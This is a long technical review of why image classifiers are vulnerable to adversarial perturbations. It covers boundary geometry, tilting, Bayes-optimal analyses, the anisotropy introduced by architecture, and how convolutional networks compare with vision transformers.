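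Deep networks have many directions in which the decision boundary is close. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, tested ResNets on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures that the networks had classified correctly. For each picture, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. For the standard network, even the fiftieth perturbation was hard to see. The boundary was usually also close along random combinations of these directions.

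Paiton and colleagues did not sort the directions by frequency, so their result does not show whether the directions in which the boundary is close consist of fine detail. The result does make the uniform margins on CIFAR-10 less surprising. If the boundary is close in dozens of perpendicular directions, an adversary confined to one frequency band is more likely to find a small perturbation that reaches it.

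Salvatore and colleagues propose a more general geometric explanation, in which the set of inputs a network confidently assigns to a class extends in almost every direction of pixel space. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a standard CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. The resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real images of a class varied along about 10 by the same measure. Any image should therefore be close to the region of every other class.

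The measure depends on how evenly variance is spread over directions, and the random starting noise already varies equally in all of them. Much of the 3,060 may therefore come from the starting noise. Still, the network confidently assigned these noise-like images to a class, so its class regions lack the steep fall in variance across directions found in natural images.

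## Does the vulnerability come from the data or from how networks learn?

Both the data and the way networks learn can make a network fragile. In the Gaussian account, low-variance directions help predict the label, so even the most accurate classifier relies on them and the fragility comes from the data. But a network can also be sensitive to low-variance directions that carry little or no information about the label. Images barely differ along these directions, so the sensitivity hardly affects the training loss, and training may leave it in place. Experiments on artificial images show that convolutional networks can learn a fragile boundary even when an equally accurate, robust one exists. The evidence from real photographs is less clear, because the more robust classifiers tested were also less accurate.

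An adversary may be unable to tell the two causes apart. In both rows of this table, x₁ has class signal 1 and variance 1, and the classifier gives x₂ ten times the weight of x₁.

| Class signal in x₂ | Standard deviation of x₂ | Accuracy | Accuracy using x₁ alone | Distance from class mean to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 92.1% | 84.1% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 84.0% | 84.1% | 0.10 |

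Both classifiers are fragile along x₂. Ignoring x₂ lowers accuracy by eight percentage points when it carries signal, but doesn't lower it when it carries none. So a network's fragility along a low-variance direction isn't enough to show whether the cause is the data or how the network learns. We also need to know how accurate a robust classifier could be.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, described how a classifier can become fragile without becoming more accurate. Suppose a linear classifier has weights w, and images do not vary at all along some direction u, so that uᵀx = 0 for every image x. Adding any multiple of u to the weights gives w' = w + ku, and

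w'ᵀx = wᵀx + k·uᵀx = wᵀx.

Every image keeps its score and label, but its distance to the boundary, |wᵀx|/‖w'‖, shrinks towards zero as k grows. The boundary tilts until it lies close to the images, and a tiny step along u then crosses it.

Real images vary at least slightly in most directions, so tilting changes some labels. For Gaussian data, Tanay and Griffin calculated the proportion. If the angle between the weight vector and its untilted direction grows from θ₁ to θ₂, the share of images that change label is

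(1/π)·[arctan(r·tan θ₂) − arctan(r·tan θ₁)],

where r is the standard deviation along u divided by the standard deviation along the untilted direction. With r = 0.001, tilting the weights from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels, while a typical image's distance to the boundary falls to about a sixth.

Tanay and Griffin measure a boundary's tilt relative to the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closer mean. Some tilt can improve accuracy, as in the Gaussian model, but tilting beyond the most accurate linear classifier makes the boundary more fragile with no gain in accuracy. They suggest that this excess tilt makes deep networks fragile, and they attribute it to overfitting, in which a classifier fits chance features of its training examples.

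Their evidence comes from linear support vector machines (SVMs), which place the boundary as far as possible from the training examples of both classes. They trained SVMs to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, using seven strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The weights pointed within about 4° of the line between the class means under the strongest penalty and about 83° away from it under the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength, where the classifier used each group of principal components roughly in proportion to its standard deviation. Penalties weaker than this shifted the weights towards low-variance components, and training error approached zero while test error rose.

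So on this task the extra weight on low-variance directions was mostly overfitting. The SVMs never tilted along directions with no variance, because a classifier can use a direction to fit its training examples only if the examples vary along it.

Regularisation prevented this only when it acted on pixel values. Tanay and Griffin also rescaled the principal components to equal variance before training, which greatly reduces the regularisation penalty for putting weight on a low-variance component. The resulting SVM had a test error of 1.5%, but a perturbation of length about 10⁻¹⁸ could change its answers. Most of its weight was on components whose variance came only from rounding errors.

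The argument for extending the SVM explanation to deep networks rests largely on how their adversarial perturbations look. The perturbations for overfitted SVMs were faint and noise-like, much like those for GoogLeNet on ImageNet. But informative low-variance directions could produce similar-looking perturbations, and the measured margins of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet are smallest at low frequencies.

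### A deep network made fragile by hand

Tanay and colleagues showed in 2018 that a nonlinear network can have the same problem. They took a four-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers and altered its first layer so that it responded strongly to low-variance components. The median perturbation needed to fool the network shrank more than twentyfold, from an l2 length of 1.5 to 0.067, but accuracy on test pictures stayed at 92.0%.

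This proves that such fragile networks can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. The original network learned from the same images, with the same low-variance directions, and withstood much larger perturbations. Tanay and colleagues call low-variance components a sufficient condition for adversarial vulnerability. This is correct in the sense that these components guarantee that a fragile classifier exists, but they don't guarantee that training will produce it.

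Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, used standard training to fit a small network to two Gaussian classes in two dimensions, and its boundary tilted along the low-variance direction. This does not settle whether the tilt came from the data or from how the network learned, because the optimal rule Σ⁻¹μ often tilts the same way.

### Weights that training never changes

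Ordinary training can leave a boundary tilted because of a network's random starting weights. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) studied networks with one hidden layer, trained on data that do not vary at all in some directions. Each training step changes a hidden unit's weights by a weighted sum of training inputs. If no input has a component along u, the weights along u never change, and their random starting values serve as k in the tilting argument.

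Melamed and colleagues proved that a small perturbation perpendicular to all the data can flip the network's answer, and that the same direction works for every input. The proof requires many more directions unused by the data than hidden units, which they regard as a limitation of their proof technique. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, even ten hidden units would require more unused directions than the picture has dimensions.

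The theory suggests two remedies: starting with smaller weights, or penalising large weights so that the unused ones shrink at every step. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits reduced to 32 principal components. The network became more robust to perturbations outside those components and to unrestricted perturbations, but its robustness to perturbations within the components hardly changed.

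Starting weights that training leaves unchanged do not seem to explain the fragility of deep convolutional networks. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures without fine detail, so the training pictures did not vary at high frequencies. If leftover starting weights were the cause, the network should have been fragile at those frequencies, but its margins were largest there. A convolutional network applies the same small filters to every frequency, so training on coarse structure also changes its response to fine detail.

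Another test is to remove the low-variance directions by projecting images onto their main principal components before training. If useless directions caused the vulnerability, this should cure it. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which this did not make networks as robust as expected.

### Informative directions learned too slowly

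Haldar and colleagues propose that the vulnerability comes from both the data and the training. In their model, the classes overlap in the high-variance directions, and only the low-variance directions separate them completely. They give the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and is usually enough to tell them apart, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies less and distinguishes the remaining cases.

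Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns the low-variance directions slowly. It uses one step size for all directions, and the direction with the most variance limits that size. Close to the optimum, the error in each weight shrinks at a rate roughly proportional to the variance along its direction. For a linear classifier under the 1/f² law, the weight on a wave with 16 cycles would need about 256 times as many steps to learn as the weight on a wave with one cycle.

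A partly trained classifier can therefore label every example correctly while putting too little weight on the beak. Its boundary is slanted and passes close to the hummingbirds and the large insects. With more training, the boundary rotates to line up with the gap between the classes and moves away from both. The classifier is fragile here because it puts too little weight on a low-variance direction, whereas in the Gaussian model fragility comes from a large weight on such a direction.

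In experiments by Haldar and colleagues, networks trained without adversarial examples became much more robust with very long training, or with second-order methods, which adapt the step to the curvature of the loss in each direction. Adding batch normalization reduced the benefit. How much these methods can help depends on how far apart the classes are in the low-variance directions. If that l2 distance is tiny, even the fully trained classifier is fragile.

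### Artificial images with a known best classifier

Nobody knows the Bayes-optimal classifier for real photographs, so a network could be vulnerable because it learned poorly or because even the optimal classifier would be vulnerable on that data. Richardson and Weiss avoided this problem in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* by generating images from known distributions.

They started with two-class problems from real datasets, such as smiling and unsmiling faces. They fitted each class with a mixture of factor analyzers, which is a sum of many Gaussians. Each Gaussian varies strongly in only a few directions (ten for faces and six for digits) and has a little independent noise in every pixel value. Together, the Gaussians can fit a curved set of images that a single Gaussian would fit badly. They then drew new training and test pictures from the two mixtures. Because they knew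 both distributions, they could compute the optimal answer for any picture by checking which class made it more probable.

They proved three theorems about when this optimal classifier is robust:

- **Equal noise in all directions.** Two Gaussian classes have covariance σ²I, and their means are a distance d apart. If σ is much smaller than d, almost no image changes class under a perturbation shorter than d/2.
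- **Symmetric mixtures.** Every Gaussian in both classes has the same pixel noise σ and equally strong variation in its main directions. Each Gaussian then lies close to a flat sheet. As σ shrinks to zero, the optimal classifier assigns an image to the class with the nearest sheet. If the sheets of different classes are at least d apart, almost every image is again safe from perturbations shorter than d/2.
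- **Asymmetric mixtures.** Suppose that for every Gaussian in one class, the variance in some direction is nearly zero, while a Gaussian in the other class varies in all directions. Then almost every image is very close to the optimal boundary.

A one-dimensional example shows why asymmetry matters. Suppose two classes both have mean zero, but one has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other has a standard deviation of 1. An input at zero is far more probable under the narrow class, but that class's probability falls so quickly that the wide class becomes more likely about 0.03 away. A tiny step can therefore change the optimal answer.

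None of the three theorems depends on the number of pixels, so high dimension alone does not make the best classifier fragile.

### How the theorems fit the Gaussian model

The two-Gaussian model gives both classes the same covariance, so it has no asymmetry of this kind, but its optimal classifier can still be fragile. The theorem on symmetric mixtures does not contradict this, because it keeps the distance between the classes fixed while the variance shrinks. Fragility depends on the l2 length of the class difference as well as its size relative to the variance. In this table, x₁ again has class signal 1 and variance 1.

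| Class signal in x₂ | Standard deviation of x₂ | Weights on (x₁, x₂) | Distance from class mean to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | (1, 0.1) | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | (1, 10) | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | (1, 1,000) | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | (1, 300) | 3.00 |

A signal of 0.001 is too small relative to the variance to get much weight. A signal of 3 gets a very large weight but does no harm, because an adversary would have to move x₂ by about 3 to reach the boundary. The optimal classifier is fragile only when the class difference is small in l2 length but large enough relative to the variance to be worth using, and low variance is dangerous because it makes such small differences useful.

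### Fragile networks on robust data

Richardson and Weiss made 12 datasets of faces based on CelebA and three of digits based on MNIST. In the symmetric version of each, every Gaussian had pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. In the asymmetric version, they added one Gaussian with much larger noise to each class. This lowered the mean perturbation needed to fool the optimal classifier from 3.1 to 0.8 for smiling faces, and from 3.0 to 0.5 for the digits 0 and 6. For faces, perturbations below about 1.5 were almost invisible, while those around 3 clearly changed the picture.

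They then trained convolutional networks, linear SVMs, and SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel on the symmetric datasets. An RBF SVM scores a picture by its distances to stored training pictures and can have a curved boundary. The table gives mean perturbation sizes for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Optimal classifier | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
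| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The networks labelled 98 to 100% of test pictures correctly on all 15 datasets, but were more fragile than the optimal classifier on every one. On three face datasets, fooling the network took only about a quarter of the perturbation needed to fool the optimal classifier. The gap was much smaller for digits, and a network that withstands perturbations of 2.22 on 4s and 5s is hardly fragile in the usual sense.

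Richardson and Weiss generated up to a million training images, but the extra data did not significantly improve robustness, and deeper or wider networks were no more robust. Adversarial training produced a robust network in only one setting, and that network was considerably less accurate, even though a robust classifier with almost perfect accuracy existed.

The linear SVM result is a reason for caution in applying the two-Gaussian model to images. The SVM was fooled by even smaller perturbations than the network was, because a flat boundary fits curved classes poorly and has to separate them using small differences. Someone who looked only at linear classifiers might conclude that the vulnerability comes from the data, although the best nonlinear classifier is robust.

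### Fragility without unequal variances

In the simplest test, each class consisted of a single face with random noise added. The noise had the same variance in every direction of the 49,152-dimensional image space. The optimal boundary is a flat surface halfway between the two faces, and crossing it requires a large, visible change. Small perturbations still fooled a convolutional network trained on these pictures.

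Unequal variances cannot explain this result, because the Gaussian rule would put weight only along the line between the two faces. The network must therefore have learned to respond to directions that carry no information about the label.

Part of the tilting argument still applies, because the noise was small compared with the distance between the faces. Suppose each mean is 30 standard deviations from the optimal boundary. If a linear classifier gives useless directions five times the total weight of the useful one, the distance from each mean to its boundary falls to about a fifth. That distance is still almost six standard deviations of the classifier's scores, so the classifier makes practically no mistakes. When classes are this easy to separate, a network gains little accuracy by ignoring useless directions, whether or not their variances are equal.

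### Do the results carry over to photographs?

Richardson and Weiss found the same ranking on real images, with RBF SVMs more robust than both convolutional networks and linear SVMs on five CelebA tasks and ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability is, at least in some situations, a failure of current learning methods.

But the robust classifiers were also less accurate. On the CIFAR-10 pairs, the RBF SVMs were on average 7% less accurate than the networks. On the real CelebA tasks, the gap ranged from 0.3 percentage points for heavy makeup and bangs to 5.0 for telling male from female faces. The Gaussian account predicts this kind of trade-off. Richardson and Weiss accept that real data may contain asymmetries that force a trade-off, and note that they searched only minimally for good SVM settings.

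Even on the symmetric faces, the RBF SVMs averaged about 95% accuracy, compared with nearly 100% for the networks. This gap matters less because the optimal classifier for those data is both fully accurate and robust. The optimal classifier for CIFAR-10 is unknown.

The artificial faces are also somewhat blurry. The mixture model replaces much of a photograph's fine detail with uniform noise, so it may remove the features that make real data fragile. When tested on real faces, networks trained on the artificial faces were about five percentage points less accurate than networks trained on real ones, so the artificial faces evidently lack some useful information. The experiment shows that training alone can create fragility, but it does not show that fine detail in real photographs is uninformative.

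The choice of networks is a further limitation. Richardson and Weiss tested plain convolutional networks with up to about 20 layers and 32 filters in the first layer, on tasks with only two classes. A modern ResNet or transformer might learn a different boundary from the same images.

The attack on the SVMs and the optimal classifier was also simpler than the one on the networks, which could have made the networks look worse by comparison. This is probably a minor problem, because a stronger attack gave similar results in the cases tested, and theory supports the figures for the optimal classifier. In the male and female dataset, pictures were on average 6.2 from the nearest sheet of the other class. Theory predicts a mean perturbation of about half that distance, or 3.1, and the measured mean was 3.3.

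Other experiments suggest that the data matter too. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set intended to contain only robust features, and found that standard training on it produced a fairly robust network. But they built the set with an adversarially trained network, so the images may have passed on some of that network's biases to the new one. Richardson and Weiss also cite a 2019 experiment by Preetum Nakkiran in which networks trained on data with only robust features became vulnerable once the data were noisy.

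More recent measurements on CIFAR-10 do not show which of the two causes is responsible. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the distance to the boundary much more than the architecture or test accuracy did, so the data alone do not determine how robust a network is. But they mainly compared standard training with adversarial training, and adversarial training also changes the optimal weights in the Gaussian model. They leave the connection between nearby boundaries and overfitting to future work.

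### Is a robust and accurate classifier within reach?

Tanay and colleagues point out that people reliably tell birds from bicycles, so robustness and accuracy cannot fundamentally conflict on that task. If so, a network that is fragile on such pictures has missed a better solution, though that solution might still be very hard to learn from a limited set of labelled pictures.

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) considers several reasons why known methods might fail. A robust classifier may not exist, may take too much data to identify, or may take too much computation to find. The paper proves that computation can be the obstacle. For some tasks, a modest amount of data determines a robust classifier, but it can't be found by any efficient algorithm in a broad class, those that learn from statistical averages over the data. None of these obstacles explains why the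 networks trained on the symmetric faces were fragile, because training the RBF SVMs on the same pictures produced fairly robust classifiers.

In *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, Hagai and Weiss (2024) used real pictures to study an even simpler method, which gives each picture the label of the closest training picture. Suppose the closest training picture of the correct class is nearer than the closest one of any other class by a margin δ. A perturbation shorter than δ/2 changes each distance by less than δ/2, so the correct class stays closest. A training picture is at distance zero from itself, so a perturbation shorter than half its distance to the nearest training picture of another class cannot change its label.

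This method had higher average accuracy under attack than TRADES, a leading form of adversarial training, on 135 two-class problems from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a set of small clothing pictures). However, the guarantee covers all test pictures only if a gap separates the classes and the number of training pictures grows without limit. The classes always overlap in the two-Gaussian model, and Hagai and Weiss cite an earlier result that the method's accuracy under attack approaches zero in that case. Their robust classifier therefore depends on a gap between real image classes and on enough training pictures to locate it.

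## How does the architecture decide which directions a network uses?

Even before training, a network's architecture makes some directions in pixel space easy to learn and others hard. A convolutional network can miss a feature that predicts the label perfectly if the feature lies along a hard direction, even when a linear classifier learns it easily. Architecture also affects adversarial perturbations, which tend to contain higher frequencies for convolutional networks than for vision transformers.

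The Gaussian rule has no preferred directions, so the variances of the data cannot explain these effects. Rotating every image in pixel space by the same matrix R turns μ into Rμ and Σ into RΣRᵀ, so the weights Σ⁻¹μ become RΣ⁻¹μ. The weights rotate with the data, so the accuracy and the distances to the boundary stay the same. If a network performs differently on rotated data, the cause must be its architecture or the way it learns.

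### One feature, many directions

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, ran this kind of test on artificial 32 by 32 greyscale images of the form

x = εyv + w,

where y is the label (+1 or −1), v is a direction of length 1, and w is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction perpendicular to v. There is no noise along v, so the sign of vᵀx always gives the label. But the signal is easy to overlook. With ε = 1 and σ = 3, it has length 1, while the noise in a typical image has length 96.

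In the Gaussian model, v is the extreme case of a low-variance direction, because it has no variance within either class and carries all the class signal. The researchers set v to one Fourier wave at a time and trained several convolutional networks on 10,000 images for each wave. The datasets are rotations of one another, so the Gaussian rule does equally well on all of them.

Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, labelled the test images perfectly for every wave and noise level. At σ = 3, the convolutional networks did well on some waves and badly on others, and a large DenseNet succeeded on only a few. All of them except LeNet fitted nearly 100% of the training images, so they had memorized noise on the waves where they did badly. With less noise, most networks generalized well for every wave, but some waves took much longer to learn.

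Pooling layers, which shrink an image by replacing each small block of values with a single number, such as their average, appear to be the main cause of the uneven accuracy across frequencies. Removing them made accuracy higher and nearly equal across frequencies. It also gives a network more adjustable weights, so having too many weights does not by itself explain the earlier failures.

### What pooling does to fine detail

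Pooling can hide fine detail through aliasing, in which different waves become indistinguishable because too few samples remain. For example, averaging neighbouring pairs in a row of 32 pixels leaves 16 values. A wave with 14 cycles across the row then becomes a faint wave with two cycles, which noise in the image's original two-cycle wave can mask.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues proved a theorem about this loss. Take a row of D pixels, a signal along a wave with ℓ cycles, and a pooling layer that keeps one value for every S pixels. After pooling, the best accuracy that any classifier can reach is

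Φ(εγ/(√2·σ)), with γ² = S·|m(ℓ)|² / Σ|m(ℓ′)|²,

where m(ℓ) is the factor by which the averaging step multiplies the wave's amplitude. The sum covers the other S − 1 frequencies ℓ′ that aliasing merges with ℓ.

For a two-pixel average, |m(ℓ)| = cos(πℓ/D). The only other frequency is ℓ + D/2, where the factor has size sin(πℓ/D). This gives γ² = 2cot²(πℓ/D), and the best accuracy is Φ((ε/σ)·cot(πℓ/D)). (A direct calculation in pixels gives the same accuracy. For wider averages, it gives a factor of 2 where the theorem has S.) For a row of 32 pixels:

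| Cycles | γ² | Best accuracy, σ = ε | Best accuracy, σ = 3ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.5 | 100% | 95% |
| 6 | 4.5 | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 75% | 59% |
| 14 | 0.08 | 58% | 53% |

Without pooling, every entry would be 100%. The problem would be worse in photographs, because the coarse wave varies more than the fine one. Under the 1/f² law, a two-cycle wave has 49 times the variance of a 14-cycle wave.

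A convolutional layer placed before the pooling layer can prevent this loss by filtering out the coarse wave. The best possible accuracy no longer depends on the frequency of v, but the speed of learning still does. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues showed that, in a linear model of such a network, the signal's effect on the curvature of the loss function is proportional to |m(ℓ)|². With a two-pixel average, this effect is about 25 times smaller at 14 cycles than at two, so gradient descent learns the finer wave much more slowly.

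These results cover linear pooling only. For real networks, which also have nonlinear layers, the better evidence is the experiment that removed pooling.

### Finding the directions without training

Fourier waves were a convenient choice of directions, but an architecture may have others that it learns more or less readily. Neural anisotropy directions (NADs) are perpendicular input directions ranked by how readily an architecture learns to separate data along them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimate them from untrained networks:

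1. Give the network random starting weights.
2. At a fixed input, measure how much the output changes with each pixel value. The resulting list of numbers is the input gradient.
3. Repeat this with many new sets of random weights.
4. Find the principal components of the gradients. In order of decreasing variance, these are the estimated NADs.

A network's outputs for inputs x and x + v differ by about vᵀg, where g is its input gradient. Over random weights, g has mean zero and covariance matrix C, so the mean of (vᵀg)² is vᵀCv. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction vᵀCv/η of random networks have (vᵀg)² ≥ η. When vᵀCv is small, few weight settings separate the two inputs clearly, which may make training less likely to find one.

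This argument covers only random weights, not training, but experiments support it. Test accuracy fell steadily as v moved from the first NADs in the list to the last. With enough training images, however, a ResNet-18 generalized perfectly whichever NAD was used as v, so late NADs are hard to learn but not impossible.

The researchers estimated each gradient by moving a pixel value up and down by 100, far outside the normal range of 0 to 1, because exact gradients did not give meaningful results. NADs therefore describe how an untrained network responds to very large changes.

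For logistic regression and for a fully connected network with one hidden layer, C is a multiple of the identity matrix, so neither has a preferred direction. In the linear pooling model, the variance of the gradient along each wave is proportional to |m(ℓ)|². With a two-pixel average, the NADs would therefore be ordered from coarse waves to fine ones.

The NADs of real convolutional networks are less orderly. Those of a DenseNet-121 do not run steadily from low to high frequency, and each of the first NADs of a ResNet-18 combines many separate frequencies, which look like the teeth of a comb in a plot of its spectrum. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that a convolutional layer that skips positions as it moves across the image is most sensitive to combinations of regularly spaced frequencies, the same ones that aliasing merges. This may explain the combs, since ResNets use several such layers.

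### Planted signals and reversed pictures

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested whether NADs matter for real pictures by adding an artificial signal to the CIFAR-10 training set. They assigned each class a direction and a sign, and set each picture's component along its class's direction to +0.05 or −0.05. They used two neighbouring NADs in the three colour channels to get enough combinations of direction and sign for ten classes. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the altered pictures and tested it on unaltered ones.

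When the signal was on the first NADs, test accuracy was very low, so the network had relied on the signal and learned little else. When it was on the last NADs, the network classified ordinary pictures almost as well as usual. In both cases the signal was perfectly linked to the label and pictures of the same class did not vary along their assigned direction, so these properties were not enough to make the network use the signal.

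In a second test, the researchers wrote each picture as a sum of NADs, reversed the order of the coefficients, and turned the result back into pixels. This keeps all the information and the same set of variances. Several convolutional networks still fitted almost all of the transformed training pictures, but their test accuracy was much lower than on ordinary CIFAR-10. By comparison, the frequency swap in *Hold me tight!* lowered a DenseNet-121's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than two percentage points. This suggests that NADs describe what is easy for these networks better than frequency does.

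NADs measure how easily a network learns features along different directions, not how vulnerable it is, and the researchers did not attack any of these networks. A feature along an early NAD is harmless if an adversary needs a large change to reverse it. A network that fails to learn a feature along a late NAD may still be vulnerable, because the noise it memorizes instead can bring the decision boundary close to the data in other directions.

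### How variance and architecture combine

*Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024) studies how a network's sensitivity to each direction changes during training. Let G be the covariance of the input gradients in untrained networks, which is the matrix that gives the NADs, and let S be the covariance of the training data. For a wide linear convolutional network with one hidden layer and pooling, they proved that the first change in sensitivity is proportional to GSG. For a wide fully connected network with one hidden layer, G is close to a multiple of the identity, and the change is proportional to S alone.

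If G and S have the same eigenvectors, the change in sensitivity along each one is proportional to g²s, where g is the architecture's initial sensitivity in that direction and s is the variance of the data in that direction. Sensitivity therefore changes first along high-variance directions, but a tenfold difference in g has the same effect as a hundredfold difference in s.

Movahedi and colleagues tested this prediction on LeNet, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, each trained to separate the animals in CIFAR-10 from everything else. They removed the normalization layers from the last two networks to make G easier to calculate. Early in training, the networks' sensitivities were more strongly correlated with GSG than with S. They conjecture that directions with very small g stay nearly unchanged throughout training. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) describes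 this conjecture as roughly the claim that NADs persist through training, and looks for similar preferred directions in networks that generate images.

A network can pass over a simple, reliable feature because of the direction it lies in. Movahedi and colleagues showed this by training networks on synthetic data with two features that each predicted the label perfectly. One was a shift along a single direction, and the other was the radius of a circle in a plane. When the architecture was sensitive to the direction of the shift, the network used only the shift. As they moved the shift to directions with smaller g, the network relied more and more on the circles, even though these need a curved boundary.

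### Small filters and high frequencies

Pooling makes fine detail harder to learn, but small convolutional filters may make it easier. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, argue that such filters are a main cause of high-frequency adversarial perturbations. Their argument has three steps:

1. Earlier theory shows that when the filters of a linear convolutional network are as wide as the image, training favors solutions that use few frequencies.
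2. Most real filters are only a few pixels wide. By the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, a filter confined to a few pixels cannot be confined to a few frequencies, so its response spreads into fine detail.
3. Adversarial perturbations follow the network's weights, so they contain fine detail too.

For example, a filter that averages three neighbouring pixels passes a third of the amplitude of the finest stripes, while one that averages seven passes only a seventh.

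The uncertainty principle explains why a small filter cannot respond only to coarse waves, but it doesn't imply that the filter must respond most to fine ones. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) also states a theorem that smaller filters concentrate more of a linear network's weight at high frequencies. The proof outline in the paper's first version gives an upper limit on the network's total weight, which alone does not show where the weight lies, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

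Caro and colleagues trained networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 with filters from 3 to 32 pixels wide. Networks with smaller filters had a larger share of their weight at high frequencies, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks. They also tested locally connected networks, which have equally small filters but learn a separate one for each position. These had less weight at high frequencies than convolutional networks, so sharing filters across the image matters as well as filter size.

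In another experiment, they added a faint pattern for each class, confined to low, middle or high frequencies, to the CIFAR-10 training and test images. The table gives the test accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers.

| Network | No pattern | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, small filters | 42.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Locally connected, small filters | 42.2% | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
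| Convolutional, full-width filters | 40.1% | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |

The high-frequency pattern was a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one, so accuracies in different columns are not directly comparable. Within each column, all three networks learned from the same data. They are all linear, meaning each class score is a weighted sum of pixel values. The Gaussian rule would give them all the same weights, so the large differences in accuracy within a column come from how each architecture learns.

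The effect of small filters also depends on the data. They seem to make a network more likely to use fine detail that predicts the label. They did not have the same effect on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where fine detail carries little useful information.

Tsuzuku and Sato also found that fully connected networks mostly lacked the sensitivity to particular Fourier waves that they found in convolutional networks trained on the same data. Changing a single pixel, even by the full brightness range, almost never changed a convolutional network's prediction. Small filters also explain why neighbouring frequencies had similar effects. When Tsuzuku and Sato trained a layer of three-pixel-wide filters to respond to one wave, it also responded to similar waves.

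### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Vision transformers are a further test because they use few convolutions. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with patches 2, 4 or 8 pixels wide and compared them with a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy. Adversarial perturbations for the transformers had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for the ResNet, especially when the patches were large. A transformer normally applies the same first-layer weights to every patch, which amounts to a convolution. Giving each patch its own weights moved the perturbations to still lower frequencies.

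Despite these changes, the attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of pictures for every network, including the transformers. With success rates this high, the test cannot show whether some networks needed larger perturbations than others.

Caro and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretrained ImageNet networks. For each network, they calculated the frequency below which half of the perturbation's energy lies. This frequency was highest for convolutional networks and lower for transformers, with hybrids of the two designs in between. The result is consistent with the ResNet-50's large high-frequency margins on ImageNet, because a convolutional network can be most sensitive to coarser waves even if its perturbations contain more fine detail than a transformer's.

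In a comparison published in June 2025, Chen and colleagues also found that attacks harm convolutional networks mainly through middle and high frequencies, and transformers mainly through low and middle frequencies. On CIFAR-10 pictures reduced to their lowest frequencies, the attack hardly affected the accuracy of convolutional networks but lowered that of transformers by 10 to 20 percentage points.

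The filter also blurs the images themselves. A test on a standard ResNet-18 avoided this problem by combining the low frequencies of an adversarial image with the high frequencies of the original, and vice versa. Middle and high frequencies again did most of the damage. The paper does not report the same test for transformers, so the evidence that transformers are vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations is less direct.

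Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, attacked pretrained ImageNet networks by changing an image's pixel values, the amplitudes of its Fourier components, or their phases. At equal image quality, changing pixels worked best against two ResNets, while changing phases worked best against two standard vision transformers and a variant called Swin. The phase attack mainly distorted high frequencies for a ResNet-50 and low frequencies for the transformers.

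Shifting a wave's phase by a given angle changes the image in proportion to the wave's amplitude, and low-frequency waves have the largest amplitudes, so an attack on phases can easily make low-frequency changes. This could explain why the attack found low-frequency perturbations, but it doesn't explain why the attack found them only for transformers and not for the ResNet-50, since it worked the same way on both.

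The attack also did not always find the best perturbation. Against the ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues got better results by changing only high-frequency phases than by changing all phases, although a perfect search over all phases would do at least as well. Their ranking of architectures also did not hold for the smallest perturbations, which are the most relevant to the distance to the boundary. These typically changed each pixel value by about one brightness step out of 255.

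Training can blur the difference between the two designs. Kim and colleagues found that DeiT-S, a transformer trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, was most vulnerable to pixel changes, as the ResNets were. A version trained without imitation was more vulnerable to phase changes, as the other transformers were. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that early claims that transformers are more robust often relied on comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks.

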